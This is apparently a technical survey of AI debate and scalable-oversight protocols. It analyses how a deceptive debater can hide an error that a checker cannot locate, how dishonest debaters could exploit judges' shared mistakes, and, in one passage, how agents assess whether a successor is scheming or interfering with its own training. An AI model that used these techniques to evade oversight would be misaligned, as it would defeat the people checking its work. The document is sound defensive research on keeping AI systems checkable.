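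Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. If x were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to that point into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. As with 91, both debaters know from a fast test (here Miller–Rabin) that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Bob can therefore only guess which range contains the factor, and Alice then splits that range into ten again. After four rounds, the chance that his chosen range still contains the factor is 1 in 10,000, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number.

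This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the example from Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, and note that it also arose naturally in experiments. The judge can't just reject every argument in which Bob reports an error he can't locate, because Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step anyone checks is right.

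The debaters could argue about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. That may work for factoring, since Bob can explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence. But an expert's suspicion of an experimental design may come from having seen hundreds of similar designs, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument that an outsider can check.

Another remedy, used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in their 2023 paper, is to make Alice write out the whole argument in advance, in steps that people could judge. This prevents her from adding obscure steps later, but it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out. For software, it would require documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

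Third, Bob could set Alice a similar problem to which he secretly knows the answer. For example, he can multiply two large primes and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she again claims that every range is empty, he knows which claim is false. But she can avoid being caught by answering "I don't know". For some kinds of problem, nobody can efficiently produce an example with a known answer. In example A, Bob could plant an error in a similar paper and see whether Alice still vouches for every step, but an error he can plant may be easier to spot than the one he is looking for.

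The problem appears in a model with two oracles. One is the judgement oracle 𝒪, and the other, 𝒟, represents what the AI systems can judge by their own intuition. Each can answer yes, no or ⊥, which means "I don't know". The assumptions are that 𝒟 can answer everything 𝒪 can, and that people could check any answer from 𝒟 through a longer series of steps.

Suppose an AI system settles a question with 1,000 judgements of its own, and spelling out each one for people takes 1,000 steps, so the full argument has a million steps. In a debate, Alice can list her 1,000 judgements, Bob can pick one, and she can spell out only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. This works if 𝒟 can answer all 1,000 questions, because Bob can compare Alice's answers with 𝒟's and pick one that differs. But if Alice chooses questions for which 𝒟 returns ⊥, Bob has nothing to compare her answers with. In the worst case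 he has to check all of them, which again takes a million steps.

### Measuring how easily errors can hide

When Bob can't locate a false sub-claim, he can pick a sub-claim at random. This works well if Alice needs many false answers to get a false verdict, but badly if she needs only one. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how easily a few false answers can change the verdict.

Let f be the aggregator for a particular claim and list of sub-claims, and let z be the list of answers that Alice gives. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing her answers to exactly those sub-claims reverses the verdict f(z). If Alice's verdict is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would give the correct verdict.

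Alice and Bob are therefore playing hide-and-seek. She chooses a sensitive block to be wrong about, he chooses one sub-claim to check, and he succeeds if it is in her block. To find her best strategy, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0 and solve this linear program:

maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every sub-claim i.

The largest possible total is ρ. Dividing the weights by ρ gives probabilities that Alice can use to choose a block. Each sub-claim is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a single check by Bob finds a false sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ.

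Bob's side is the dual program, which gives a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 to every sub-claim:

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in B, for every sensitive block B.

By a standard theorem about linear programs, the smallest possible total is also ρ. If Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim in whichever sensitive block Alice chose. Li and colleagues point out that he needs to know only how the verdict depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

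In example A, suppose there are 99 earlier papers, the aggregator is a majority vote, and Alice says that 66 papers support the claim. A majority is 50, so the verdict changes only if she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its total weight is at least 1, and the weights of all the papers sum to 66/17, or about 3.9.

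No other choice of weights has a smaller sum. To see why, imagine the 66 papers in a circle and take each run of 17 neighbours as a block with weight 1/17. There are 66 runs, each paper is in 17 of them, and Alice's total is also 66/17. Bob should therefore pick one of the 66 papers at random, and if the verdict is false, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a paper that Alice is wrong about. (Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a two-thirds majority because they work with fractions of the literature and don't round to whole papers.)

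| Aggregator | Alice claims support from | Wrong answers that reverse the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 50 papers | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 | 51 papers | 2 | 25.5 |
| Majority of 99 | 60 papers | 11 | 5.5 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 papers | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 99 papers | 50 | 2.0 |
| All 99 must support | 99 papers | 1 | 99 |

Alice can't safely lower ρ by exaggerating. If 50 papers support the claim and she says 66 do, her verdict is true but 16 of her answers are false. Checking one of the 66 at random would expose a false answer 24% of the time.

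ρ also depends on which verdict Alice defends, and rejecting a bad submission can take far less checking than accepting a good one. If every paper must support the claim, ρ is 99 when Alice says yes. But if she says no and names one paper that fails, Bob has to check only that paper, and ρ is 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of probabilities. They call an aggregator ρ-stable at a claim if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the verdict changes with probability at most ρδ. This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Chen and colleagues use a stricter condition, ε-robustness, which requires the verdict to stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. This implies that ρ is at most about 1/ε.

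### Vetoes and trade-offs

Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy judgements if a single wrong judgement would overturn it. That is sensible for the literature vote, since a careful reader would call the evidence split if 50 papers supported a modelling assumption and 49 didn't. But a paper with 20 claims that must all be correct has a ρ of 20 even if every claim has excellent support.

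Example B has ten leaves, and if all ten must hold, ρ is 10. The alternative was to reject any recommendation that goes over budget and to score the other nine leaves. With equal weights and a pass mark of 80%, at least eight of the nine must hold. Suppose Alice claims all ten leaves. A wrong answer about the budget is enough to reverse the verdict, but otherwise two wrong answers are needed. Bob gives the budget leaf a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of ½, so ρ is 5.5. He should check the budget 18% of the time and each other leaf 9% of the time.

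If Alice admits that one of the nine scored leaves fails, any further error reverses the verdict, and ρ rises to 9. Lowering the pass mark to 60% makes the recommendation easier to check, because the team has agreed to accept a worse one. Six leaves are then enough to pass, and ρ is 3.25 if Alice claims all ten.

The score also lets other leaves outweigh the comparison with a rival experiment. If the recommendation must be at least as good as each of eleven rivals, every comparison is a veto and ρ is at least 11. Allowing the recommendation to be worse than one rival would halve the contribution of these comparisons to ρ, but that rival might be the experiment the team should run.

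If the rule in example C is acceptable only when it treats each of the 32 kinds of patient acceptably, ρ is 32. If the clinic tolerates up to three failures, it takes four wrong answers to reverse a claim that all 32 are fine, and ρ falls to 8. But this aggregator would accept a rule that fails three kinds of patient, perhaps because they can't travel. Whether that is tolerable is a moral question, and the fact that the looser standard is easier to check doesn't settle it. In the literature vote, high sensitivity is a sign of weak evidence, but here it follows from the view that each group of patients matters.

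Some sensitive leaves don't need a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the optimistic possibility that the claims that matter divide into precise ones, such as mathematical proofs, and ones that rest on noisy evidence. Debaters could then supply machine-checkable proofs for the first kind and use debate for the second. In example B, a program can add up the costs, so the budget leaf can be taken out of the debate, which lowers ρ from 5.5 to 4.5. This would not help much in example C, where most of the vetoes are judgements about how to treat people.

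### Where redundancy helps

More evidence of the same kind doesn't lower ρ if the proportions stay the same. With 660 supporting papers out of 990, ρ is 4, slightly higher than with 66 out of 99.

Separate routes to the same conclusion do help. In example A, the agent might test its main result with different control variables, a second dataset and a different statistical method. If any two successes are enough and Alice claims that all three tests succeeded, two of her answers must be wrong to reverse the verdict, so ρ is 1.5. If all three tests had to succeed, one wrong answer would reverse it, and ρ would be 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about software. A reviewer who can't find a bug by reading the code can ask for many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

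Polling several people about each leaf protects the verdict against a careless judge, but it doesn't make Alice's errors easier to find, because being wrong about one paper can still be enough to make her verdict wrong. Suppose all 99 papers must support the claim and three people judge each one. Reversing the verdict now takes two wrong answers about the same paper, out of 297 answers. Bob can give every answer a weight of ½, so ρ is 148.5, which is higher than with one judge per paper.

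The PCP theorem gives a general way to add redundancy for purely mathematical problems. It shows how to rewrite a proof so that a verifier who reads only three random bits has a real chance of noticing an error. However, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box, so it can't make arguments about human judgement robust. AISI asks whether theorists could find a substitute. In other areas, threshold theorems show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one, for example by error correction, but nobody has proved one for arguments in ordinary language.

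### Misreading the request

An AI system has to decide what a request means before it can collect evidence. In example B, the system assumed the team wanted to know whether to continue work on its study app, and the leaf about stopping that work makes sense only if that assumption is right. If the team actually wanted a result it could publish by the summer, the recommendation could be useless even if every leaf were true.

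AISI lists this as an open problem. It expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point, such as the step of elaborating the problem before presenting several pieces of evidence. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that everyone, including Bob, knows these points, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

ρ barely reflects this difficulty. Suppose Alice adds the leaf "the team wants to decide whether to continue work on the app", with a veto. This raises ρ from 5.5 to 6.5, and Bob checks the new leaf about 15% of the time, twice as often as any of the nine scored leaves. But no amount of other evidence can make up for a mistake in it. If the system has a 10% chance of having misread the request, the team has roughly a 10% chance of getting a good answer to the wrong question, however many studies support that answer.

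The problem is worse if Alice never states her reading as a sub-claim. The wording of the other leaves then includes the assumption, and Bob cannot address it, just as he cannot address any other omission.

In example B, the simplest remedy is for the system to ask the team before it starts. In example A, it can ask whoever wrote the brief. Asking the manager who made the request doesn't work in example C, because the dispute is over what "acceptable" should mean, and the manager has no special authority to decide that.

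Some redundancy is possible here too. The system could list three plausible readings and make a recommendation that is acceptable on at least two of them. If Alice claims that it is acceptable on all three, this step has a ρ of 1.5. But someone has to choose the three readings, and that choice is now the sensitive step, because the whole verdict can still be wrong if the list leaves out what the team meant.

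AISI suggests a different approach, based on its expectation that accidental mistakes will do less harm than intentional ones. It wants a theorem showing that an argument can be less stable if people only have to rule out intentional mistakes. This is plausible because an honest system that misreads the request will usually give an answer that looks slightly off, while a deceptive one can search for an interpretation under which its preferred answer passes. The theorem would have to define "intentional" in a way that doesn't depend on knowing what the system is thinking.

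### Evidence that fails together

A low ρ doesn't show that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and each of those 66 verdicts has a 5% chance of being wrong. For simplicity, assume the other 33 verdicts are correct.

- If the errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more occur together is about two in a hundred million.
- If one shared cause makes all 66 wrong or none of them, the chance of a false majority is 5%.
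- If errors always come in groups of exactly 17, the chance can reach 19%, which is the bound ρδ.

All three cases have the same ρ. The bound is still useful because it covers every possible pattern of correlation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally used conditional probabilities in their definition, meaning the chance of one error given the answers to other sub-claims, which caused a mistake in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall chance of error.

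The bound depends on the 5% being accurate, but shared causes make that figure hard to measure. If all the papers depend on the same survey, we learn little more about the survey's chance of being wrong by checking 1,000 of them than by checking one.

Known dependencies are relatively easy to handle. Suppose 45 of the 66 supporting papers reuse one survey. Alice can add "this survey is sound" as a separate sub-claim on which all 45 depend. A flaw in the survey would then reverse the verdict by itself, so ρ rises by one, to 4.9, and Bob checks the survey about 20% of the time. Without this sub-claim, he might check one paper after another and find that each had analysed the flawed data correctly.

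Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about dependencies that nobody has noticed. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). In their example, an agent produces ten papers that each give evidence against scheming. Together these look very reassuring, unless all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

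For example, if each of the ten papers has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they are instead misleading exactly when the shared theory is false, and the theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20%. The assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

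Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the research shares methods and assumptions. Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal the correlation. Suppose papers A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong, and paper C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three papers are independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% that full independence would imply. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't do this fail at once.

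Using fewer papers makes the dependencies simpler, but someone has to select the papers, and if an AI agent does so, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter most. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. The new work would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from it alone. People would have less to read, but the original papers could still share a mistake, and new work that captured their findings well would reproduce it.

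Another option is to use Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks can combine evidence without treating it all as independent, but someone has to know which dependencies to include. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols don't handle this problem satisfactorily. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that are correlated in complicated ways.

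AISI treats the independence of evidence as a separate research problem. It asks how people can tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, which notion of independence the theorems require, and for which subjects that notion holds. It suspects that the answer differs between evidence from large experimental databases and abstract argument in philosophy or mathematics. The bound in the corrected stability condition holds without independence, which removes part of this difficulty. But people still need to know about dependencies to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be wrong, and to decide whether ten papers provide more evidence than one.

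AISI also asks whether oversight methods could settle questions about independence. This looks feasible in the survey case, where Bob can claim that 45 papers use the same data and a person can check a few of their methods sections in minutes. Settling the question is much harder when the papers share an unstated assumption. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Bob may well have made the same assumption.

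## Stating how much human checking is saved

With ρ = 4, one check of one split has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false verdict. A team can't budget for oversight from that figure alone. It has to keep four quantities separate: how many judgements people make, how long each judgement takes, how much computing the debaters do, and how many times the debate has to run before anyone can rely on the verdict. Each extra run adds judgements and computing but doesn't change how long a judgement takes. A low bound on one quantity can look impressive only because another is very large.

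The word "query" can also mislead, because debaters query the judgement oracle 𝒪 too. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that when a debater queries 𝒪, an AI system predicts what a person would say. Only the judge's queries go to human raters, and only during training. Once the system is in use, users trust Alice's output as long as Bob finds no flaw. Human work is therefore measured by the number of judgements raters make per training debate.

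### Writing out the whole argument

"Doubly-efficient" means that an honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. Suppose the reference procedure has T steps. Alice writes them all out, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters need O(T log T) time, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The judge's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of one question, because it takes about log₂ T bits (about 20 for a million steps) to identify the step Bob chose.

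Cross-examination lets the judge skip the rest of the transcript, because the participants can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. Without cross-examination, Alice describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. People still make only a constant number of judgements, but the judge's time grows with the memory the procedure uses.

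These bounds require a complete argument in which people could judge every step, and an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Under those conditions, an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If Alice also has to propose the solution, the number of judgements stays constant as long as people could verify her supporting argument in T steps.

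Human judges vary in their answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse an oracle that answers randomly. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. In their example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might say 3/4 for "this study has a clear methodological flaw". The debaters then settle the answer with a random number that both help generate, so neither controls it. If Bob objects to her figure, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

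For this version, the procedure must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The debate then takes O(K²) human judgements, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate can raise that rate. K can be as large as a multiple of T, but the saving disappears once K reaches about √T.

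"A constant number of judgements" need not be a small number. Even when K = 1, the judge in the published protocol makes about 20 million judgements (192 × 150² × ln 100 samples) to test Alice's figure to within 1/600. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 600,000 for 99% confidence at that precision. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

### Splitting the claim during the debate

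Prover-estimator debate (2025) does not require Alice to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it for cases in which Bob knows that an argument contains a flaw but can't find it. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that sub-claim until they reach a leaf, which a person judges.

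Finding a mistake is now Alice's job. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick a range where Bob's figure is badly wrong.

Each debate takes one human judgement, but Bob may need a great deal of computing. His work is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²,

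measured in calls to systems like Alice. Here η is the extra average payoff that Alice might still gain by deceiving him. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to represent every combination of answers to the q sub-claims. It is 64 for two-way splits and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers, so the bound is useful only for narrow trees.

The payoffs are also small. An honest Alice with a stable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels. To guarantee that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, η has to be 1/25,600, which multiplies Bob's work by about 655 million. Developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, but if individual payoffs vary widely, it takes many debates to distinguish an average of 1/256 from zero.

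This guarantee holds only on average and depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Stability matters only for accepting true claims. Bob can still win on average against false claims even when the arguments are unstable, but an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will also lose.

### Catching a lie with probability ρ^−d

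The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems with a simpler game:

1. Alice answers the main claim.
2. She splits it into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the verdict she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the verdict to her answers. If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using the weights from the sensitivity calculation, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
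5. After d levels, a person judges the leaf. Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

To see why this works, suppose Alice's main answer is false. If she passes steps 2 and 3, her wrong answers to the sub-claims form a sensitive block, so Bob's weights give him at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them. If he does, Alice is defending a false claim one level down, and the same argument applies there. After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a false claim is at least ρ^−d, and in that case the person checking the leaf finds that her claim is false.

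If an honest Alice has a tree whose sensitivity stays within the limit, she wins every run, whatever Bob does. People can therefore repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice loses even once. After about ρ^d log n runs, the chance of missing a lie is less than one over a power of n. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for each side, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does.

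Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human answers are, must make at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

queries to 𝒪. The proof finds a set of leaves that the checker is unlikely to ask about but that together determine the verdict. Reversing the human answers to exactly those leaves reverses the correct verdict, and the checker sees no difference unless it happens to ask about one of them.

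This lower bound requires every split in the tree to have a sensitivity of at least ρ. It also requires human judgement to be a black box and every leaf to be a different question. If all the leaves were the same question, a human would need to answer it only once.

The lower bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which people make only a constant number of judgements. Bob could play many runs, predict the human verdict at each leaf, and send a person only one leaf that he expects them to reject. This would take one human judgement, but it works only if Bob predicts well and tries to win. For a guarantee that doesn't depend on Bob, a program could draw the sub-claims and people could judge every leaf it reaches.

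### Using one AI system instead of two

Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues think these assumptions may be unrealistic and study protocols with a single, untrusted prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no such protocol can work for every computation that consults a black box. If the output depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer, so no human checking is saved.

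Their one-query protocol avoids this problem by relying on the oracle's algebraic structure, which human judgement lacks. Their other protocols require the computation to be ε-robust. In the one that needs the fewest human judgements, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to a complete list of questions and answers. It then proves that this list leads to the stated output. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and people check the answers. This takes O(1/ε) human judgements but protects only against provers with limited computing power. Protecting against any prover raises the bound to roughly d/ε, where d is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

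*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a later paper that constructs further proofs for computations with an oracle, credits Chen and colleagues with starting this line of work. It describes their protocols as covering only certain classes of such computations.

Robustness is harder to confirm than sensitivity because it is a property of the true answers, which nobody has in full, whereas Bob calculates sensitivity from the answers Alice has stated. The computation also has to be fixed at the start, so the prover can't choose how to split a claim as the discussion develops.

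### Bits read are not judgements made

*Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) uses a different measure, debate query complexity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to reach the right answer. Suppose a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one she got wrong. The judge reads that address and the values of the gate and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits.

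They prove that O(log n) bits are enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide, and that any function that depends on all n bits of its input needs at least log₂ n. For an input of a million bits, they say about 20 queries are enough. That is close to the minimum, while the upper bound is 43 if the circuit has n² gates.

Forty-three bits would still be very little to read, but none of them has to be a human judgement. The judge checks that a gate follows its logical rule, which a program could do. In example A, a single bit might record whether an expert finds a published paper sound, which can take hours to determine. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement oracles as an open problem, so their bound can't be used to estimate expert time.

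### The full claim for example A

Suppose the paper claims that a modelling assumption is justified. This claim splits into 99 sub-claims, each of those into 99 more, and so on for three levels. At every level, a claim is true exactly when most of its sub-claims are, and when it is true, at least 66 of the 99 are true. Suppose also that Alice can find these splits and answer the sub-claims correctly, and that people never misjudge a lowest-level sub-claim. Then running the sensitivity-based protocol 191 times, with one human judgement each time, will always accept a true claim and will reject a false one with probability at least 95%.

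Li and colleagues give only the general bound, so the figures here were calculated separately. The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so the chance that 191 runs all miss it is at most (63/64)¹⁹¹, just under 5%. Without rounding ρ up from 3.9, 174 runs are enough. The lower bound for the same tree and error rate, also with ρ = 4, is 58 queries, so no other protocol can improve on 191 by much more than a factor of three.

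Comparing 191 with 970,299 exaggerates the saving, however, because people can confirm a majority of 99 sub-claims by checking only 50 supporting ones at each split. That gives 50³ = 125,000 leaves, so the protocol uses about 650 times fewer judgements, not 5,000 times fewer, than the smallest full check.

| Way of checking the claim | Human judgements | AI work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check a full majority | 125,000 | Finding the tree | Catches every false claim |
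| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Writing out all 970,299 leaves | Catches every false claim if Bob finds the wrong step |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 per debate | Infeasible at this width | Mostly right answers, on average over many claims |
| Sensitivity-based protocol | 191 | 56,727 answers from Alice | Catches each false claim with probability at least 95% |
| Single prover | About 590 | Answering all 970,299 leaves, plus a cryptographic proof | About 95%, against a prover with limited computing power |

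The single prover needs more judgements because the verifier samples all the leaves equally. If at least two-thirds of the sub-claims are on the correct side at every split, a liar has to change at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves, or about 0.5% of them. The sensitivity-based protocol, by contrast, looks only among answers that support Alice's verdict.

If Alice says at every level that only 50 of the 99 sub-claims are true, ρ is 50. One run catches a lie with probability 1/125,000, so 95% confidence takes about 374,000 runs. That is about three times as many judgements as checking all 125,000 leaves she relies on. Refusing such sensitive arguments saves work but also means rejecting some true claims.

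Independent runs save little or no checking on small trees, partly because they can draw the same leaf twice. The ten leaves in example B had a ρ of 5.5, so 95% confidence takes 15 runs, and the team would do better to check each leaf once. In example C, a clinic that accepts no failures among its 32 kinds of patient would need 95 runs. If it tolerates three failures, it needs 23 runs, compared with 29 judgements to confirm directly that 29 kinds are treated acceptably.

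### Allowing for mistakes by the judge

The claim for example A depends heavily on people never misjudging a leaf. If each judgement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 191 runs with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁹¹, or about 98%. A rule that rejects the claim after one loss would therefore reject nearly every true claim.

People could count Alice's losses instead. Over 191 runs, an honest Alice loses about four on average. If she lies and each run has only a 1/64 chance of exposing her, she loses about seven. Those averages are too close for 191 runs to separate the two cases reliably. It takes roughly 1,300 runs to cut the chance of mistaking either case for the other to 5%.

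Having five people judge each leaf and taking the majority takes less human time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 leaves, and an honest Alice has about a 1.5% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs. But this requires 955 judgements, which take 239 hours at 15 minutes each. That is three times the total time spent by the panel of five experts, who each spend two days on the entire paper.

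Most of these extra judgements are unnecessary. People can ask one judge first and call the other four only if the first verdict goes against Alice. A lie can now go undetected if the first judge mistakenly sides with her, so the number of runs rises slightly, to 195. For a true claim, the expected total is about 210 judgements, or 53 hours, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is about 0.9%.

Neither method helps with shared errors. If all the judges misunderstand the same statistical test and so misjudge 2% of the leaves that the protocol might draw, an honest Alice still has about a 98% chance of losing at least one run, however many judges there are. A dishonest Alice can exploit shared errors by resting her false answers on leaves that people wrongly accept. If Bob chooses which leaf goes to a person, he can search for true leaves that people wrongly reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues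 left open which computations debate can verify when 𝒪 is wrong about some questions.

### Finding the splits

The bound for the sensitivity-based protocol includes a term, T_D, for the time Alice takes to produce each split. Li and colleagues assume she can find a suitable tree but don't say how long this takes. People needed several weeks to write each tree for the machine-learning replication tests. If Alice can't find a split that stays within the sensitivity limit, she loses even when her claim is true.

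Bob's calculation can also be difficult, because 99 sub-claims can have too many sensitive blocks for him to list. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, which treats every paper alike, but a rule that combines vetoes, weights and exceptions may have no such shortcut.

### Learning what the judge accepts

The debaters also have to learn how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory largely ignored this. Even if there is a winning argument for the right answer, a system in training still has to find it. Lechner and colleagues also expect AI systems to surpass people more by learning facts about the world than by solving computationally hard problems, so they think learning should be central to the theory.

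In the model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives an answer and exchanges arguments with a Responder, and a judge says which answer the debate supports. The debaters know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge actually uses. They see each verdict but never learn the right answer. The quantity measured is the number of wrong answers the Proposer gives over T rounds.

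If the debaters cooperate, the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee is D, which Lechner and colleagues call the debate learning dimension. They calculate D by imagining an opponent who chooses the questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, while remaining consistent with at least one of the possible judges. If D is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a finite limit.

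When the debaters compete, the training target matters. In one example, the same question comes up every round and the Proposer has two possible arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the right verdict whatever the Responder says. After the other, the judge follows the Responder. If the Proposer always gives the right answer with the conclusive argument, the Responder loses all T rounds. Every Responder strategy therefore has a worst-case loss of T and is optimal by that measure, even always agreeing with the Proposer.

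With such a Responder, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument keeps winning and never changes. The Proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. Lechner and colleagues recommend measuring the Responder's regret instead, which excludes rounds it could not have won. A Responder that minimises regret challenges the inconclusive argument, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5 in total.

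They also argue that cooperation can work better than competition. In their example, the judge's verdict on one question reveals the right answer whatever the debaters say. On the other questions, the debaters know the right answer but must guess which argument is conclusive. Competing debaters that minimise worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

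This example is weaker evidence against competition than it looks, because the fault seems to lie mainly in the worst-case standard. The Proposer can't avoid losing about half of the debates in which it has to guess the argument, so it can meet a worst-case standard even if it also gives wrong answers to the question that the judge has already settled. But a competing Proposer could meet the same standard by guessing its arguments at random and remembering the judge's answer, and would then make at most one mistake on that question.

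The results on misjudged rounds are more worrying for an efficiency claim. If the verdict is wrong in k rounds, then for some sets of possible judges, every learner's number of mistakes is at least proportional to kD. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kD mistakes on average. In standard online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of bad feedback.

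For example, if people misjudge 2% of 10,000 training debates, the number of misjudged debates, k, is 200. With a dimension of 10, a good standard learner makes about 200 mistakes plus a smaller correction. In debate, the number of mistakes can be on the order of 2,000, although the theorem doesn't fix the constant. Another example in the paper gives explicit figures. With a faultless judge, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train, but 200 misjudged rounds can raise that average to at least 300.

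These figures come from specially constructed sets of judges, so they don't predict how real systems will train. But they show that averaging out errors in the final verdict isn't enough if the debaters learned from a judge who made similar errors. Judgements used in training therefore need to be counted separately from the 191 used to check one claim.

An efficiency claim with all these parts could take the following form:

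"This result holds for every instance in family F of size at most n, provided that the decomposition has depth at most d and sensitivity at most ρ, the debaters can find it and answer its sub-claims, and the judges' errors satisfy condition E. With r runs, protocol P accepts an output with probability at least c if reference procedure M would accept it, and rejects an output with probability at least 1 − s if M would reject it. The r runs use at most h human judgements of at most t minutes each, and w steps of AI work, not counting the g judgements used to train the debaters. The acceptable way of carrying out M that needs the fewest judgements uses h₀."

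## When competent judges disagree

An efficiency claim compares a protocol with a reference procedure M, and M depends on who answers the questions. In example C, suppose the appointment rule puts patients who have missed two appointments behind those who have missed none. One doctor accepts this, because somebody else could have used each missed slot. Another objects that the people who miss appointments are often those who can't get time off work. Both doctors know the same facts, and two more weeks of thought might not change either one's mind. They are different oracles, so anyone making an efficiency claim has to specify whose judgement it is about.

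### A separate claim for each judge

The theorems about debate relativise, meaning that they hold for every oracle, so they hold separately with each doctor as the judge. The oracle 𝒪ⱼ gives judge j's answers, and the rule is acceptable to j if M outputs yes when 𝒪ⱼ answers its questions. The protocol then has the stated chance of exposing any false claim about j's verdict, whether or not the judges agree with each other.

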